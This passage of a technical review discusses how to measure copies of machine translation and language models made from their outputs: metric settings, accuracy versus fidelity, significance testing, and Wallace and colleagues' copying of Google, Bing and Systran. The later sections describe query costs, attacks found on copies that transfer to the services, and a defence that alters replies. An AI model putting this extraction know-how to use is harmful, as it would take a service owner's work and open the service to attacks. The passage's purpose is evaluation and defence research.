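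The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. BERTScore matches each candidate token to the most similar reference token, and the average of these similarities is the precision. Doing the same for each reference token gives the recall. Matches are not clipped, so two tokens can be matched to the same token. The usual score is again F with equal weights.

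Suppose the model gives "sites" and "places" a similarity of 0.90, and each of the seven unchanged words a similarity of 0.98 to its counterpart. Identical words can score below 1 because the words around them differ. Precision, recall and F are then all (7 × 0.98 + 0.90) / 8 = 0.97.

An optional setting gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is −ln of the share of reference sentences that contain it. A word in one sentence out of 100 gets a weight of 4.6, and a word in half of them gets 0.69, so a mismatch in a name or a technical term lowers the score more than a mismatch in "the".

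Raw BERTScores are high even for bad candidates. Zhang and colleagues measured this by pairing a million sentences from the web with other sentences chosen at random, and averaging the scores. They call the average the baseline, b. On the same pairs, BLEU was about 0. To make BERTScore easier to read, they offer a rescaled version:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

A random pair then scores about 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. The documentation for their software, *bert-score 0.3.13*, gives an English example that scores 0.959 raw and 0.759 rescaled, so b is about 0.83. With that b, the invented example above would fall from 0.97 to 0.82.

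Rescaling does not change which of two systems scores higher, but it can make two papers look contradictory. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, He, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied how a service could mark its output so that its owner could recognise copies. For unmarked output, they reported BERTScores of 94.4 for translation and 91.4 for summarisation. A year later, in *CATER*, He and colleagues reported 65.9 and 22.1 for similar models on the same benchmarks, although the BLEU score had barely changed, from 30.3 to 31.1.

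With a baseline of 0.83, a raw score of 94.4 becomes about 67, so rescaling probably accounts for the drop in the translation score. It does not fully account for the drop in the summarisation score, because 91.4 becomes about 49, more than twice the figure in *CATER*. The ROUGE-L score also fell, from 35.0 to 31.2. The test set grew from 200 articles to about 11,000, which may have contributed, as may the choice of language model behind BERTScore.

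### Why papers need to report their settings

Post argues that "BLEU" names a family of methods that give different scores for the same text. The main cause is tokenisation, the way a program splits text into the units it counts. Suppose both versions of the "rooms" sentence end with a full stop. If the program leaves the stop attached to "rooms", each sentence has eight units and the candidate scores 70.7, as before. If the program treats the stop as a separate unit, each sentence has nine units, and the score rises to 75.1 because the extra unit matches.

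Post measured the effect on one online system's translations in twelve language directions. For German to English, the system scored 31.2 when Post split the text with a widely used tokeniser from the Moses translation toolkit, and 33.0 when the official scoring program of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) split it. For English to Russian, the WMT program gave the lower score, 32.0 against 33.3, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. The typical difference between common methods was about one point, which is more than the improvement many papers claim.

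Ignoring capitalization raised the German–English score further, from 33.0 to 34.2. The name of a test set can also be ambiguous. The WMT 2014 English–German set exists in versions of 2,737 and about 3,000 sentences, and many researchers did not say which they used. Post tried to work out the settings behind seven well-known papers and could not do so with certainty for four, including the one that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

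Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that takes untokenised text and tokenises it itself. It also downloads the references, so that researchers cannot alter them by accident. With each score, it prints a line listing the settings for capital letters, the language pair, the number of references, the smoothing, the test set, the tokeniser and the program version. Two SacreBLEU scores are comparable if these lines are the same. *TensorBLEU* still calls SacreBLEU the gold standard for published scores.

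*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) reviewed 769 papers and found that many copied BLEU scores from earlier papers to compare with their own, which was rare before 2015. Even in 2020, some of these papers did not use SacreBLEU, and those that did often left out the line of settings. The review also shows that standardising punctuation and splitting the text more finely can raise BLEU by several points without changing the translations.

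In their 2021 paper on copying models, He and colleagues processed all their translation data with Moses. If they computed BLEU on the processed text, Post's warning against comparing such scores with SacreBLEU scores applies to theirs.

Papers need to be just as specific about ROUGE. In *CATER*, summaries from the model without a mark scored 37.7 on ROUGE-1, 15.4 on ROUGE-2 and 31.2 on ROUGE-L, so "a ROUGE score" could mean any of these three numbers. A paper should also say whether it reports recall or F, which version of ROUGE-L it uses, and whether it cut summaries to a fixed length or reduced words to their stems before counting.

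The parser is the most important setting in SPICE. *Video Description* (2018) gives the example of "white dog swimming through river". If the parser labels "swimming" as the object and "dog" as its attribute, the tuples will not match those of a correctly parsed reference, and a good caption will get a very low score. A different parser, or a later version of the same one, can give the same caption a different score.

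BERTScore depends on the language model, the layer that supplies the vectors, the weighting of rare words and rescaling. The *bert-score 0.3.13* documentation shows a line of settings like SacreBLEU's. The line in its English example lists RoBERTa-large, layer 17 and no weighting of rare words.

### Which scores can be compared?

Scores from different metrics have no common unit. The "sites" sentence, with one wrong word in eight, scores 70.7 on BLEU and 87.5 on ROUGE-L. In the 2021 experiments by He and colleagues, the same captions scored 19.5 on SPICE and 94.2 on BERTScore. Neither number is a percentage of anything a reader would recognise as quality.

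Comparing scores across tasks is no safer. The same paper reports 30.3 BLEU for translation, 35.0 ROUGE-L for summarisation and 19.5 SPICE for captioning. The captioner's score is the lowest of the three, but its BERTScore was almost equal to the translator's and higher than the summariser's. BERTScore is not a reliable way to compare models across tasks either. People describe a picture in more varied ways than they translate a sentence, and a summariser must choose what to include, so an equally good system can end up further from its references in one task than in another.

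Raw SPICE scores can be misleading even within a single task. The captioner scored 19.5 out of 100, while people's captions scored 7.4 in the 2015 contest, but this does not mean that the captioner was better. The contest used 40 references for each picture, while most pictures in the same collection have five, and merging 40 scene graphs lowers recall.

Test sets also differ in the languages they cover. With WMT's own tokenisation, the online system in Post's experiment scored 36.9 from Russian into English and 19.9 from English into Turkish. Some of that gap may reflect worse translations, but Turkish also uses one word where English often uses several. One wrong ending can therefore stop the whole Turkish word from matching, while an English translation with a similar error could still get credit for the other words.

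Results on the same benchmark can disagree for reasons that are hard to trace. On German–English translation, a 2021 paper by He and colleagues reports 40.4 BLEU for the pretrained model mBART, while their later paper *CATER* reports 35.2. The 2021 paper used 200 randomly chosen test sentences and *CATER* used the standard 3,003. This may not explain the gap, because the scores for the smaller models in the two papers differ by less than a point and are higher in *CATER*.

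The scores are most useful for comparing two systems with the same inputs, references and settings. If one translator scores 30 and another 33 under those conditions, the difference comes from their translations.

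## What should the copy's output be compared with?

A copy's BLEU score against human references measures task accuracy, and its BLEU score against the victim's output measures fidelity. A paper that reports "BLEU" for a copy therefore needs to specify which text it used as the reference.

### One metric, two questions

Wallace and colleagues use "inter-system BLEU" to mean a copy's BLEU score against the victim's translations. This score and the score against human translations can rank copies in opposite orders. Suppose the reference is again "other places in the country had similar rooms", and the victim writes "other sites in the country had similar rooms", which scores 70.7 against the reference.

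| Copy's output | BLEU against the reference | BLEU against the victim |
|---|---|---|
| other sites in the country had similar rooms | 70.7 | 100 |
| other places in the country had similar halls | 84.1 | 54.1 |

The second copy is closer to the human translation and further from the victim.

Fidelity has the practical advantage of needing no human labels, as *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, points out. A researcher can measure it on any input that the victim will answer, including kinds of text for which nobody has written references, though each test input requires a query. Nevertheless, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of attacks on image classifiers, that many papers on model stealing report too few of the relevant measures for readers to judge an attack.

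### How far can accuracy and fidelity separate?

Suppose the victim and the copy each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each question has one right answer. If they have no missed questions in common, they disagree on 40 and agree on 60. If they miss the same 20 questions and give the same wrong answers, they agree on all 100. Two models with the same 80% accuracy can therefore agree on anywhere from 60 to 100 of the questions.

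If two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4. They will agree on about 64 to 68 questions, depending on how often their wrong answers match, so a fidelity of 66% would be no sign of copying. It helps to report the share of questions both models get right, which *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) calls joint accuracy. Subtracting it from fidelity gives the share on which both models give the same wrong answer.

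If two models have accuracies of a% and b%, the percentage of inputs on which they agree is at least a + b − 100 and at most 100 minus the gap between a and b. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second therefore looks like a better copy of the third than the first does, even if all three were trained independently.

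For text, the lower limit no longer applies, because two perfect translators may never write the same sentence. They will usually share many words, but the number depends on how much freedom the task allows. The upper limit still applies, because a copy that reproduces all of the victim's outputs must also get the same score against the references.

### What "93% of the victim's score" means

Suppose a victim scores 30.0 BLEU against human translations and its copy scores 27.9, which is 93% of the victim's score. This ratio describes accuracy, because both scores are measured against the human translations. A model that had never seen the victim's output would have the same ratio if it also scored 27.9. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, makes the general point that similar scores support a claim about one metric, and that treating them as proof of similar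 behaviour requires an additional assumption.

The ratio of a copy's score to its teacher's also doesn't show how capable the copy was before it was trained on the teacher's output. In the mathematics experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on text from a 14-billion-parameter teacher reached 97% of the teacher's average score. The same student reached 98% after ordinary training on worked solutions, without the teacher.

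The copy's score as a percentage of the victim's also depends on the scale. If the victim has a raw BERTScore of 0.95 and the copy has 0.93, the copy has 98% of the victim's score. After rescaling with a baseline of 0.83, the same outputs score 0.71 and 0.59, and the copy has only 83% of the victim's score.

A ratio above 100% is possible, and it proves that the copy is not perfectly faithful, since a perfect copy would score exactly 100%.

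### What is a high fidelity score?

Before calling a copy faithful, a researcher needs to know what models would score without any copying. Wallace and colleagues found that two translation models of the same design, trained on the same human translations with different random seeds, had an inter-system BLEU of 62.1. Such a model scored only about 34.6 against the human translations. An inter-system BLEU of 60 may therefore be no higher than separately trained models would reach, even though it is well above the usual translation scores of around 30.

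The simplest baseline is the copier's own model before it trains on the victim's outputs. Ramesh and colleagues measured the BLEU score between the written reasoning of a 0.5-billion-parameter student and that of its 14-billion-parameter teacher. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score was 47.3 before distillation and 51.4 after. The student had already trained on worked solutions to similar problems, which probably explains most of the resemblance. Without the earlier score, a reader could wrongly attribute all of the resemblance to distillation.

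Even a rise from this baseline may not show that the student has copied the teacher. On another dataset, MultiArith, the same student's final answers matched the teacher's 73.7% of the time before distillation and 84.7% after. But its accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to between 86.2% and 91.2% depending on the training method. Because the teacher was right 96.2% of the time, any student that improved this much would agree with it more often, whichever teacher it had been trained on.

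Comparing the copy with an independently trained model is a better test of whether the copy learned anything peculiar to the victim. Jagielski and colleagues trained an image classifier on a tenth of the public ImageNet collection, using its human labels, and compared it with a victim that another group had trained on a billion Instagram images. The classifier's fidelity to the victim was 85.0%, based on each model's five most likely labels. Training the same design on the victim's labels raised fidelity to 86.4% and accuracy by almost as much, from 83.5% to 84.8%.

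For a stricter comparison, Stanton and colleagues distil a second student in the same way from a different teacher, then compare both students with the first teacher. This accounts for the general benefits of distillation as well as the difficulty of the test. If the two students score about the same, the first student agrees with its teacher mostly because it is a good model. For translation, this would mean training one copy on the victim's outputs and another on a comparable service's outputs, then scoring both against the victim.

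### Retraining with a new seed

The 62.1 that Wallace and colleagues measured is how closely someone could match the victim with its design and training data but none of its outputs. A copy can exceed this baseline because the victim's outputs contain information about the choices that particular model makes. Researchers can compute the baseline when they have trained the victim themselves, but only the owner of a commercial service can compute it for that service.

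Retraining the copy on the same queries and replies shows how much of its behaviour is due to chance. If two such copies disagree on 10 of 100 labels, then for each of those 10, at least one copy must differ from the victim, so their average fidelity can't exceed 95%. The copier can calculate this limit without querying the victim again.

Jagielski and colleagues argue from this kind of variation that training alone cannot guarantee high fidelity. The 93.4% agreement in their clothing experiment was on a test where the models were about 90% accurate. Agreement was easiest to achieve on the most typical examples of each kind of clothing. On pictures altered to fool the victim, it was 67.1%, and rose only to 73.6% when copy and victim shared starting weights and order of examples. Someone who would use the copy to find the victim's weaknesses would care most about pictures like these.

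This limit is tighter for some tasks than for others. Stanton and colleagues got over 99% agreement when they distilled a small digit recogniser into a network of the same design, using enough pictures. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 kinds of object, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on about 77% of test pictures, whether or not the two had started from the same random weights. Agreement on the training pictures approached 100% only when they started the student part of the way towards the teacher's final weights, which a copier with black-box access can't do.

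### Comparing the victim with itself

If the service samples its text, a researcher can send each test input twice and score the second set of outputs against the first. If that score is 55 BLEU, there is no reason to expect a copy to reach 100.

The victim's self-comparison score is a useful yardstick, but a copy can exceed it. Suppose the victim writes "verde" 60% of the time and "verdosa" 40% of the time. Two of its outputs match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A copy with the same probabilities also matches the victim 52% of the time, but a copy that always writes "verde" matches it 60% of the time, so the less faithful copy scores higher. A copy that scores above the victim's self-comparison may be producing the victim's most common answers too often. Sampling several outputs from each model for the same input and comparing their variety would reveal this.

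A victim that uses greedy choice or beam search normally scores 100 against itself, so any shortfall belongs to the copy.

### Is a difference in scores real?

A copy might beat a baseline by a point only because of which sentences were in the test set. For a measure that averages one score per sentence, a standard formula gives the margin of error. Corpus BLEU is not such an average, so the formula does not apply. *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) proposes bootstrap resampling, which imitates drawing new test sets by repeatedly drawing sentences from the one available.

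To put an interval on the difference between two systems:

1. From a test set of, say, 3,000 inputs, draw 3,000 at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute both systems' scores on this new set and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and sort the 1,000 differences.
4. Discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval.

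The bootstrap is paired because both systems get the same inputs in each round. A batch of difficult sentences then lowers both scores, so their effect largely cancels out in the difference. Koehn's own paired test counts how often one system wins, and winning 95% of the rounds is sufficient evidence that it is better.

A researcher can use this method to test whether a copy is less accurate than the victim, by scoring both against the human references. They can also test whether the copy is more faithful than a baseline model, by scoring the copy and the baseline against the victim's outputs. In both cases, when the program draws an input, it must also draw every text that belongs to that input.

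Suppose the copy scores 0.6 BLEU below the victim, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 0.2. We can't conclude from this test set that the copy is worse, because the interval includes zero, or that the two are equally good, because a deficit of 1.4 points would also fit the data.

Small test sets leave wide intervals. Koehn scored a Spanish–English system on 30,000 sentences and got 28.9, then drew samples of 300. One sample gave an interval of 26.5 to 30.7. Across 100 samples, 97 of the intervals contained 28.9, slightly better than the intended 95. He also recorded how often the paired test found the better of two systems:

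| True difference in BLEU | 300 sentences | 600 sentences | 3,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 10% | 30% |

These rates do not apply directly to copies. If the copy and the victim write nearly the same sentences, their scores should rise and fall together, and the test may detect smaller differences. Still, He and colleagues used 200 test sentences in 2021, which is a small sample for detecting a gap of a point or less.

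The choice of sentences matters as well as their number. When Koehn took 300 consecutive sentences at a time, the scores ranged from 21 to 37, because neighbouring sentences share a topic and style. Taking the 300 from all over the collection narrowed the range to 27–31.

*Statistical significance testing* (2020) reports that SacreBLEU has included bootstrap resampling since version 2.0, and warns against relying too much on such tests. The bootstrap interval covers only the choice of test inputs. If the copier trained the copy once, a lucky seed could produce a real difference that appears on every test set but would disappear in the next training run. To rule that out, the copier needs to train several copies with different seeds.

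### Do accuracy and fidelity diverge in practice?

The classic evidence comes from image classifiers. Stanton and colleagues distilled a network into another of the same design on CIFAR-100, adding increasing numbers of artificial pictures to the training set. As the set grew, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate on test pictures. With few added pictures, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and matching the teacher more closely removed that advantage.

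When the teacher was a group of three networks that averaged their predictions, fidelity and accuracy rose together. This teacher was much better than the student, so the student had more to gain from imitating it. The most accurate students were still not always the most faithful. In a related test with a group of five networks, the best training method for fidelity reached about 86% agreement, but other methods gave the best accuracy. Students taught by an unrelated teacher often agreed with the five-network group nearly as much as its own students did.

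In another experiment, closer to a copier's situation, they trained teachers on half of the CIFAR-100 training pictures. They then trained one student on that half and another on the half the teachers had not seen, using only the teachers' labels. The student trained on the unseen half was more faithful but less accurate. Someone copying a commercial service generally has to use inputs the victim never trained on, so this suggests that accuracy could understate the copy's fidelity as well as overstate it.

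The students in these experiments had access to the teacher's full probabilities, which someone copying a text generator usually lacks. Stanton and colleagues also found low fidelity in a text classifier, but they did not test text generators.

Ramesh and colleagues extended the question to language models, using students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 19 tasks in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and instruction following. For mathematics and common-sense reasoning, they measured top-1 agreement, the share of final answers on which student and teacher matched. For mathematics and instruction following, they computed BLEU between the two models' written output and called this score reasoning fidelity.

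They then used Spearman's rank correlation to test whether the students that did best were also the ones closest to their teachers. The correlation is 1 if two measures rank the students in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the measures were unrelated. The paper rounds p-values to one decimal place, so 0.0 means less than 0.05.

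| Mathematics task | Correlation with answer agreement (p) | Correlation with reasoning BLEU (p) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | −0.63 (0.0) | −0.25 (0.1) |
| SVAMP | −0.37 (0.0) | −0.07 (0.7) |
| GSM8K | −0.33 (0.1) | 0.01 (0.9) |
| AQuA | −0.18 (0.3) | −0.09 (0.6) |
| SingleEq | −0.12 (0.5) | −0.12 (0.5) |
| AddSub | −0.09 (0.6) | 0.01 (1.0) |

None of the correlations for common-sense reasoning or instruction following was statistically significant. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that a student model that imitates its teacher closely is not necessarily better, and suggest that effective students depart from their teachers' outputs.

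The second part of that conclusion seems too strong. "Student performance" in these correlations appears to mean improvement from distillation, because the paper reports a correlation of −0.83 between performance and student size on MultiArith, even though larger students scored higher. Small students improved most and, because they were less accurate, agreed with the teacher least. On MultiArith, the 0.5-billion-parameter student gained at least 10 points and agreed with the largest teacher 84.7% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter student gained at most 0.3 points, but it and the teacher were both right so often that they must have agreed at least 92.7% of the time. Differences in student size could therefore produce a negative correlation between agreement and improvement even if imitation helped every student.

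The near-zero correlations for reasoning BLEU also don't rule out a real relationship. The mathematics results cover 33 combinations of teacher, student and training method, and a real correlation of 0.3 could easily go undetected in a sample of that size.

Individual answers show more clearly that resembling the teacher's output is different from being correct. In two SVAMP problems, a student followed its teacher's steps but made a mistake, writing 37 blocks instead of 33 in one and calculating 28 × 4 as 56 in the other. Both outputs had high BLEU scores against the teacher's. In a third problem, the student used entirely different steps and got the right answer. Replacing BLEU with a measure based on sentence vectors would have changed little, since the two correlated at 0.97.

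Other work on language models supports the weaker claim that performance can transfer without the details. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) examined 1,955 training examples that a teacher had memorised but an ordinarily trained model of the student's size had not. The student predicted new text better than the ordinary model, but it had memorised only 18 of those examples. Dankers and Raunak found that translation models inherited more memorisation, so the amount probably depends on the training method and task. In the 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, copying methods rank differently by accuracy than by fidelity.

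*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), however, found a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the benefit of distillation in students with the same design as their teachers. The correlation was particularly relevant when training data were scarce, though fidelity never reached 100%. The two measures can therefore rise together, but neither can replace the other.

### What if the copier only wants accuracy?

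A competitor who wants to sell translations may not care whether the copy behaves like the victim, because buyers normally choose the service with better translations, whether or not it resembles the other. Jagielski and colleagues call the competitor's motive theft, as opposed to reconnaissance for a later attack, and describe task accuracy as the easiest goal.

Wang accepts that distillation need not preserve all of a teacher's behaviour, and that some of it is not worth preserving. For distillation, a score against human references is the right measure, and low fidelity is not a failure. The copy should then be compared with the best model the competitor could have built without the victim. If the copy is no more accurate than that model, the queries did not improve quality, although they may have saved the competitor the cost of collecting human translations.

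Some buyers do need fidelity. Suppose a publisher has written software to correct the victim's habitual mistakes with product names. If a copy has the same BLEU score against human references but makes different mistakes, the software won't correct them. Fidelity also matters to a victim's owner who wants to show that a rival copied its service. The owner needs evidence that the rival's outputs are more similar to the victim's than an independent model's outputs are. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of copying, because independent developers can reach the same accuracy.

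## How closely have translation systems been copied?

Before copying the services of Google, Bing and Systran in 2020, Wallace and colleagues practised on translation models they had trained themselves. They measured both accuracy and fidelity, whereas later papers on copying translators have often reported accuracy alone. The services have changed since, so the results describe them only as they were in 2020.

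### Victims with a known design

Wallace and colleagues first trained German–English victims on TED talks. The main victim was a Transformer that used greedy choice. The easiest copy to train shared the victim's design and queried it with the German sentences from the victim's training data. Other copies used either European Parliament speeches, with three times as much data, or a convolutional network, an older design that processes a sentence through windows of neighbouring words. One copy used both. The researchers also trained a Transformer to copy a convolutional victim.

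The Transformer victim scored 34.6 BLEU on talks and 19.8 on news, a kind of text it had not trained on. The convolutional victim scored 34.3 and 19.2.

| Victim | Copy | Queries | Copy's BLEU on talks | Inter-system BLEU on talks | Copy's BLEU on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Transformer | Talks | 34.4 | 69.7 | 19.9 |
| Transformer | Transformer | Parliament | 33.9 | 67.7 | 19.3 |
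| Transformer | Convolutional | Talks | 34.2 | 66.2 | 19.2 |
| Transformer | Convolutional | Parliament | 33.8 | 63.2 | 18.9 |
| Convolutional | Transformer | Talks | 34.2 | 69.7 | 19.3 |

The paper's text gives the highest inter-system BLEU as 70.5, but the highest score in its table is 69.7, which the paper also reports later for an undefended copy.

The four copies of the Transformer differ by only 0.6 BLEU in accuracy but by 6.5 in fidelity. Someone who looked only at the scores against human translations would think the unfamiliar queries and the different design had made the copies hardly any worse.

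Even the most faithful copy was far from identical to its victim. It scored 69.7, close to the 70.7 that the "sites" sentence got with one wrong word in eight.

The best copy scored 69.7 against its victim and the worst scored 63.2, while two models that differed only in random seed scored 62.1 against each other. The worst copy's 1.1-point margin is more impressive than it looks because that copy and its victim had different designs and different training sentences. A convolutional network trained on human translations of parliamentary speeches, rather than the victim's outputs, would presumably have scored well below 62.1 against the victim. Wallace and colleagues did not train one, so it is unclear how much of the 63.2 came from the victim's outputs.

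On news, the copies were again about as accurate as their victims, and two of them scored 0.1 higher. The paper doesn't report inter-system BLEU for news, so these results are only weak evidence of fidelity outside the victim's own domain.

### Google, Bing and Systran

Wallace and colleagues copied the commercial services by sending each one about 4.5 million English sentences from the WMT 2014 training set and training a large Transformer on the German translations. They also compared each service's scores on the WMT 2014 training and test sentences. The scores were about equal, which suggests that the services had not been trained on this public data.

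| Service | BLEU on news, service | BLEU on news, copy | BLEU on talks, service | BLEU on talks, copy | Inter-system BLEU on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

Each copy reached 98% or 99% of its victim's score on news. The copies scored up to 0.9 points below their victims on talks, which were unlike the queries. The copies of Google and Bing were each half a point less accurate than their victims on news, but their fidelity differed from each other's by two points. Systran was the weakest translator on news and had the most faithful copy.

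These inter-system scores are not directly comparable with the 62.1 from the earlier experiment. That baseline is for translating talks from German into English, with capitalization ignored, while the services' scores are for translating news from English into German, with capitalization counted. The paper does not show how similar two unrelated English–German systems would have been on this test set.

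The researchers could have measured a baseline by scoring the copy of Google against Bing's translations, or the services against one another. They also trained an ordinary English–German Transformer on the human translations in the WMT set, for a test described below. Its inter-system BLEU with Google would have been a good baseline, but the paper does not report it.

One sentence in the paper's appendix shows copies reproducing peculiarities of their victims' translations. The English sentence describes the photon as "an extraordinarily banal boson" that lets us read an article, and as the "messenger" of the electromagnetic force. Systran and its copy both translated "boson" as *Sohn* ("son"), spelled "photon" as *Foton* and used *Botenstoff*, a word for a chemical messenger. Bing and its copy both left "messenger" in English, while Google and its copy both wrote *Bote*. The copies also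 made mistakes of their own. Google's copy put "photon" in the wrong grammatical case, and Bing's copy misspelled the German for "extraordinarily". An independently trained model would be unlikely to translate "boson" as *Sohn*, but this is a single example that the researchers selected.

They also copied Google's Nepali–English service, using about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and two million from the web. Google scored 22.1 BLEU, the copy 22.0, and the best public system 15.1. The copy's lead of almost seven points over the best public system is the clearest evidence that the queries gave the copier something commercially valuable. The paper reports no inter-system BLEU for Nepali, so the result covers only accuracy.

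### What the queries cost

The English sentences came to about 641 million characters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that translating them through Google's API would cost $12,803 at 2020 prices. Bing offered a $6,000 subscription that covered up to a billion characters.

Their lowest estimate, $10, is for collecting the translations from a free web demonstration. They assume that each sentence takes five seconds, for a total of 6,207 machine hours, on computers rented at 0.16 cents an hour. The demonstration would also have to accept millions of free requests. None of the estimates includes the cost of training the copy.

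*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that the companies need no special protection against this attack, because each run copies only one language pair and the services support over 100 languages. Copying every pair would take more than 5,000 runs, each with its own collection of real sentences, so a rival might as well build a translator from scratch. At Google's API price, 5,000 runs of this size would cost about $64 million.

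That seems right for copying a whole service, though a rival would need far fewer runs if it translated everything through English. The number of runs does not protect a single valuable language pair. For Nepali, the best public system, which was built from scratch, had scored much lower than Google's.

### Do copies share their victims' weaknesses?

Wallace and colleagues also used their copies to search for inputs that the services would get wrong. An error found on the copy *transfers* if it also occurs on the service. Transfer suggests that the two models process that input similarly.

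They tried this on 200 English sentences. In one test, they changed a few words so that a particular German word in the translation became its opposite. This worked on the copies for 77% to 87.5% of sentences, usually with about a tenth of the input changed. In another test, they turned the input into nonsense while keeping the copy's translation the same, which worked for 88% to 91% of sentences. The table shows how often these changes transferred to the services.

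| Service | Inter-system BLEU | Reversed words that transferred | Nonsense inputs that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 65.6 | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 67.7 | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 69.0 | 23.0% | 11.0% |

Some errors transfer even between unrelated models. As a baseline, attacks found on the ordinary Transformer trained on human translations transferred to Google 8.8% of the time. The paper does not specify the kind of attack, but it describes this rate as about half that of the copy, which fits the nonsense inputs better than the reversed words. Whichever kind it was, the copy shared more of Google's weaknesses than the ordinary model did.

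The evidence for Bing and Systran is weaker. Neither has an ordinary-model rate for comparison, and some of their transfer rates are not far above Google's 8.8%. Each rate is based on fewer than 200 successful attacks, so the margin of error for the reversed words is roughly five to seven percentage points.

Systran's copy was the most faithful by inter-system BLEU but had the lowest transfer rate for nonsense inputs, while Google's was the least faithful but had the highest. Some of this difference could be due to the services themselves, since some may be easier to fool than others.

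The researchers also used the copy of Systran to find a phrase that spoiled the translation of almost any sentence it was added to. With the phrase added, Systran's translations scored 5.5 BLEU against its original ones, compared with about 60 when the researchers added random word pieces instead. A phrase found using the copy of Bing caused Bing to drop the phrase and the text after it in 76 of 100 trials. These effects are large, but without the same test on an ordinary model, it is hard to say how much they depended on copying.

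Attacks seem to transfer uncommonly between unrelated translators. *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation using Paraphrase* (2022) tested eight systems with a different kind of attack, which rewords the input while trying to preserve its meaning. Attacks that succeeded on one system seldom worked on another. Frequent transfer from a copy to the original is therefore better evidence that the two behave alike, although transfer rates for different kinds of attack are not directly comparable.

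### A defence that misleads the copy

Wallace and colleagues then tried to make a victim harder to copy by having it sometimes return a different translation that was still good but would push the copy's training in the wrong direction.

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. The gradient is a long list of numbers, one for each weight, from which the program works out the direction of the next step. Let g be the gradient from the victim's original translation and g̃ the gradient from an alternative. The defence looks for the alternative with the largest angle between the two, which means the smallest value of

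cos θ = (g · g̃) / (|g| |g̃|)

The victim's owner cannot calculate this for the real copy because the copy's weights are unknown. As a stand-in, the researchers used ten versions of a Transformer, saved at different stages of its training. For each input, the defence works as follows:

1. The victim writes its original translation and 100 alternatives, using several forms of beam search and sampling.
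2. The program discards every alternative that scores below a set BLEU threshold against the original.
3. It calculates the angle for each remaining alternative and picks the largest.
4. If that angle is bigger than average, the customer gets the alternative. Otherwise the customer gets the original, as also happens when no alternative passes the threshold.

In the paper's "rooms" example, discussed in earlier sections, the victim's original was "other places in the country had similar rooms." With the full stop counted as a word, "other sites in the country had similar rooms." scores 75.1 against it, which would pass a threshold of 70 but not 80. "Some other places in the country had similar rooms." scores 88.0, which would pass 80 but not 90. A customer would probably be satisfied with either.

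The researchers tested the defence at thresholds of 90, 80 and 70 on a copy with the same design and source sentences as the victim. It altered 27% of replies at a threshold of 90, 38% at 80 and 29% at 70.

| Threshold | Inter-system BLEU | Nonsense inputs that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

The paper illustrates the effect on accuracy with one pair of results but does not state the threshold used. The copy's score fell from 34.5 to 32.7 BLEU and the victim's from 34.6 to 33.8, so the victim's lead grew from 0.1 to 1.1. Simply offering a worse translator would have lowered both scores equally, with no benefit to the owner.

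Fidelity fell much further than accuracy. The copy lost 1.8 points against human translations, or about 5% of its score. Inter-system BLEU fell by at least 5.8 points, or 8%, at the mildest threshold, and by 16.2 points, or 23%, at 70, the strictest threshold for the copier. The copy still translated fairly well, but its wording matched the victim's less closely. The paper does not specify whether the copy was scored against the victim's original translations or the altered ones. If the latter, some of the fall came from the victim becoming less predictable.

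At thresholds of 80 and 70, inter-system BLEU was below 62.1, the score two separately trained models had reached on this language pair. By that measure, the copy was less like its victim than an unrelated model would be. Yet attacks transferred from the copy at least 27% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of the data. The researchers call the 11.5% baseline very rough, and it may be too low for this copy because those two models had no training sentences in common. Still, it seems a copy can differ from its victim in wording and keep many of its weaknesses.

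The defence removed between a fifth and two fifths of the transfer above that baseline. It requires the service to generate 100 extra translations for each input and calculate gradients for them. The test somewhat favoured the defender because the ten stand-in models and the copy were all Transformers.

Liu and colleagues tested three newer defences that alter a model's replies on general language models, with uneven results. ADS weakened copies trained with generated follow-up questions but had little effect on those trained with plain sequence-level training. DOGe had mixed effects, and Trace Rewriting weakened copies more consistently, but only modestly. A service cannot normally know which training method a copier will use.

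### Copies that beat their victims

Someone copying a translation system may want it only for one kind of text, such as legal documents. Xu, He and colleagues (2021) showed in *Student Surpasses Teacher* that such a copy can translate that text better than the service it learned from.

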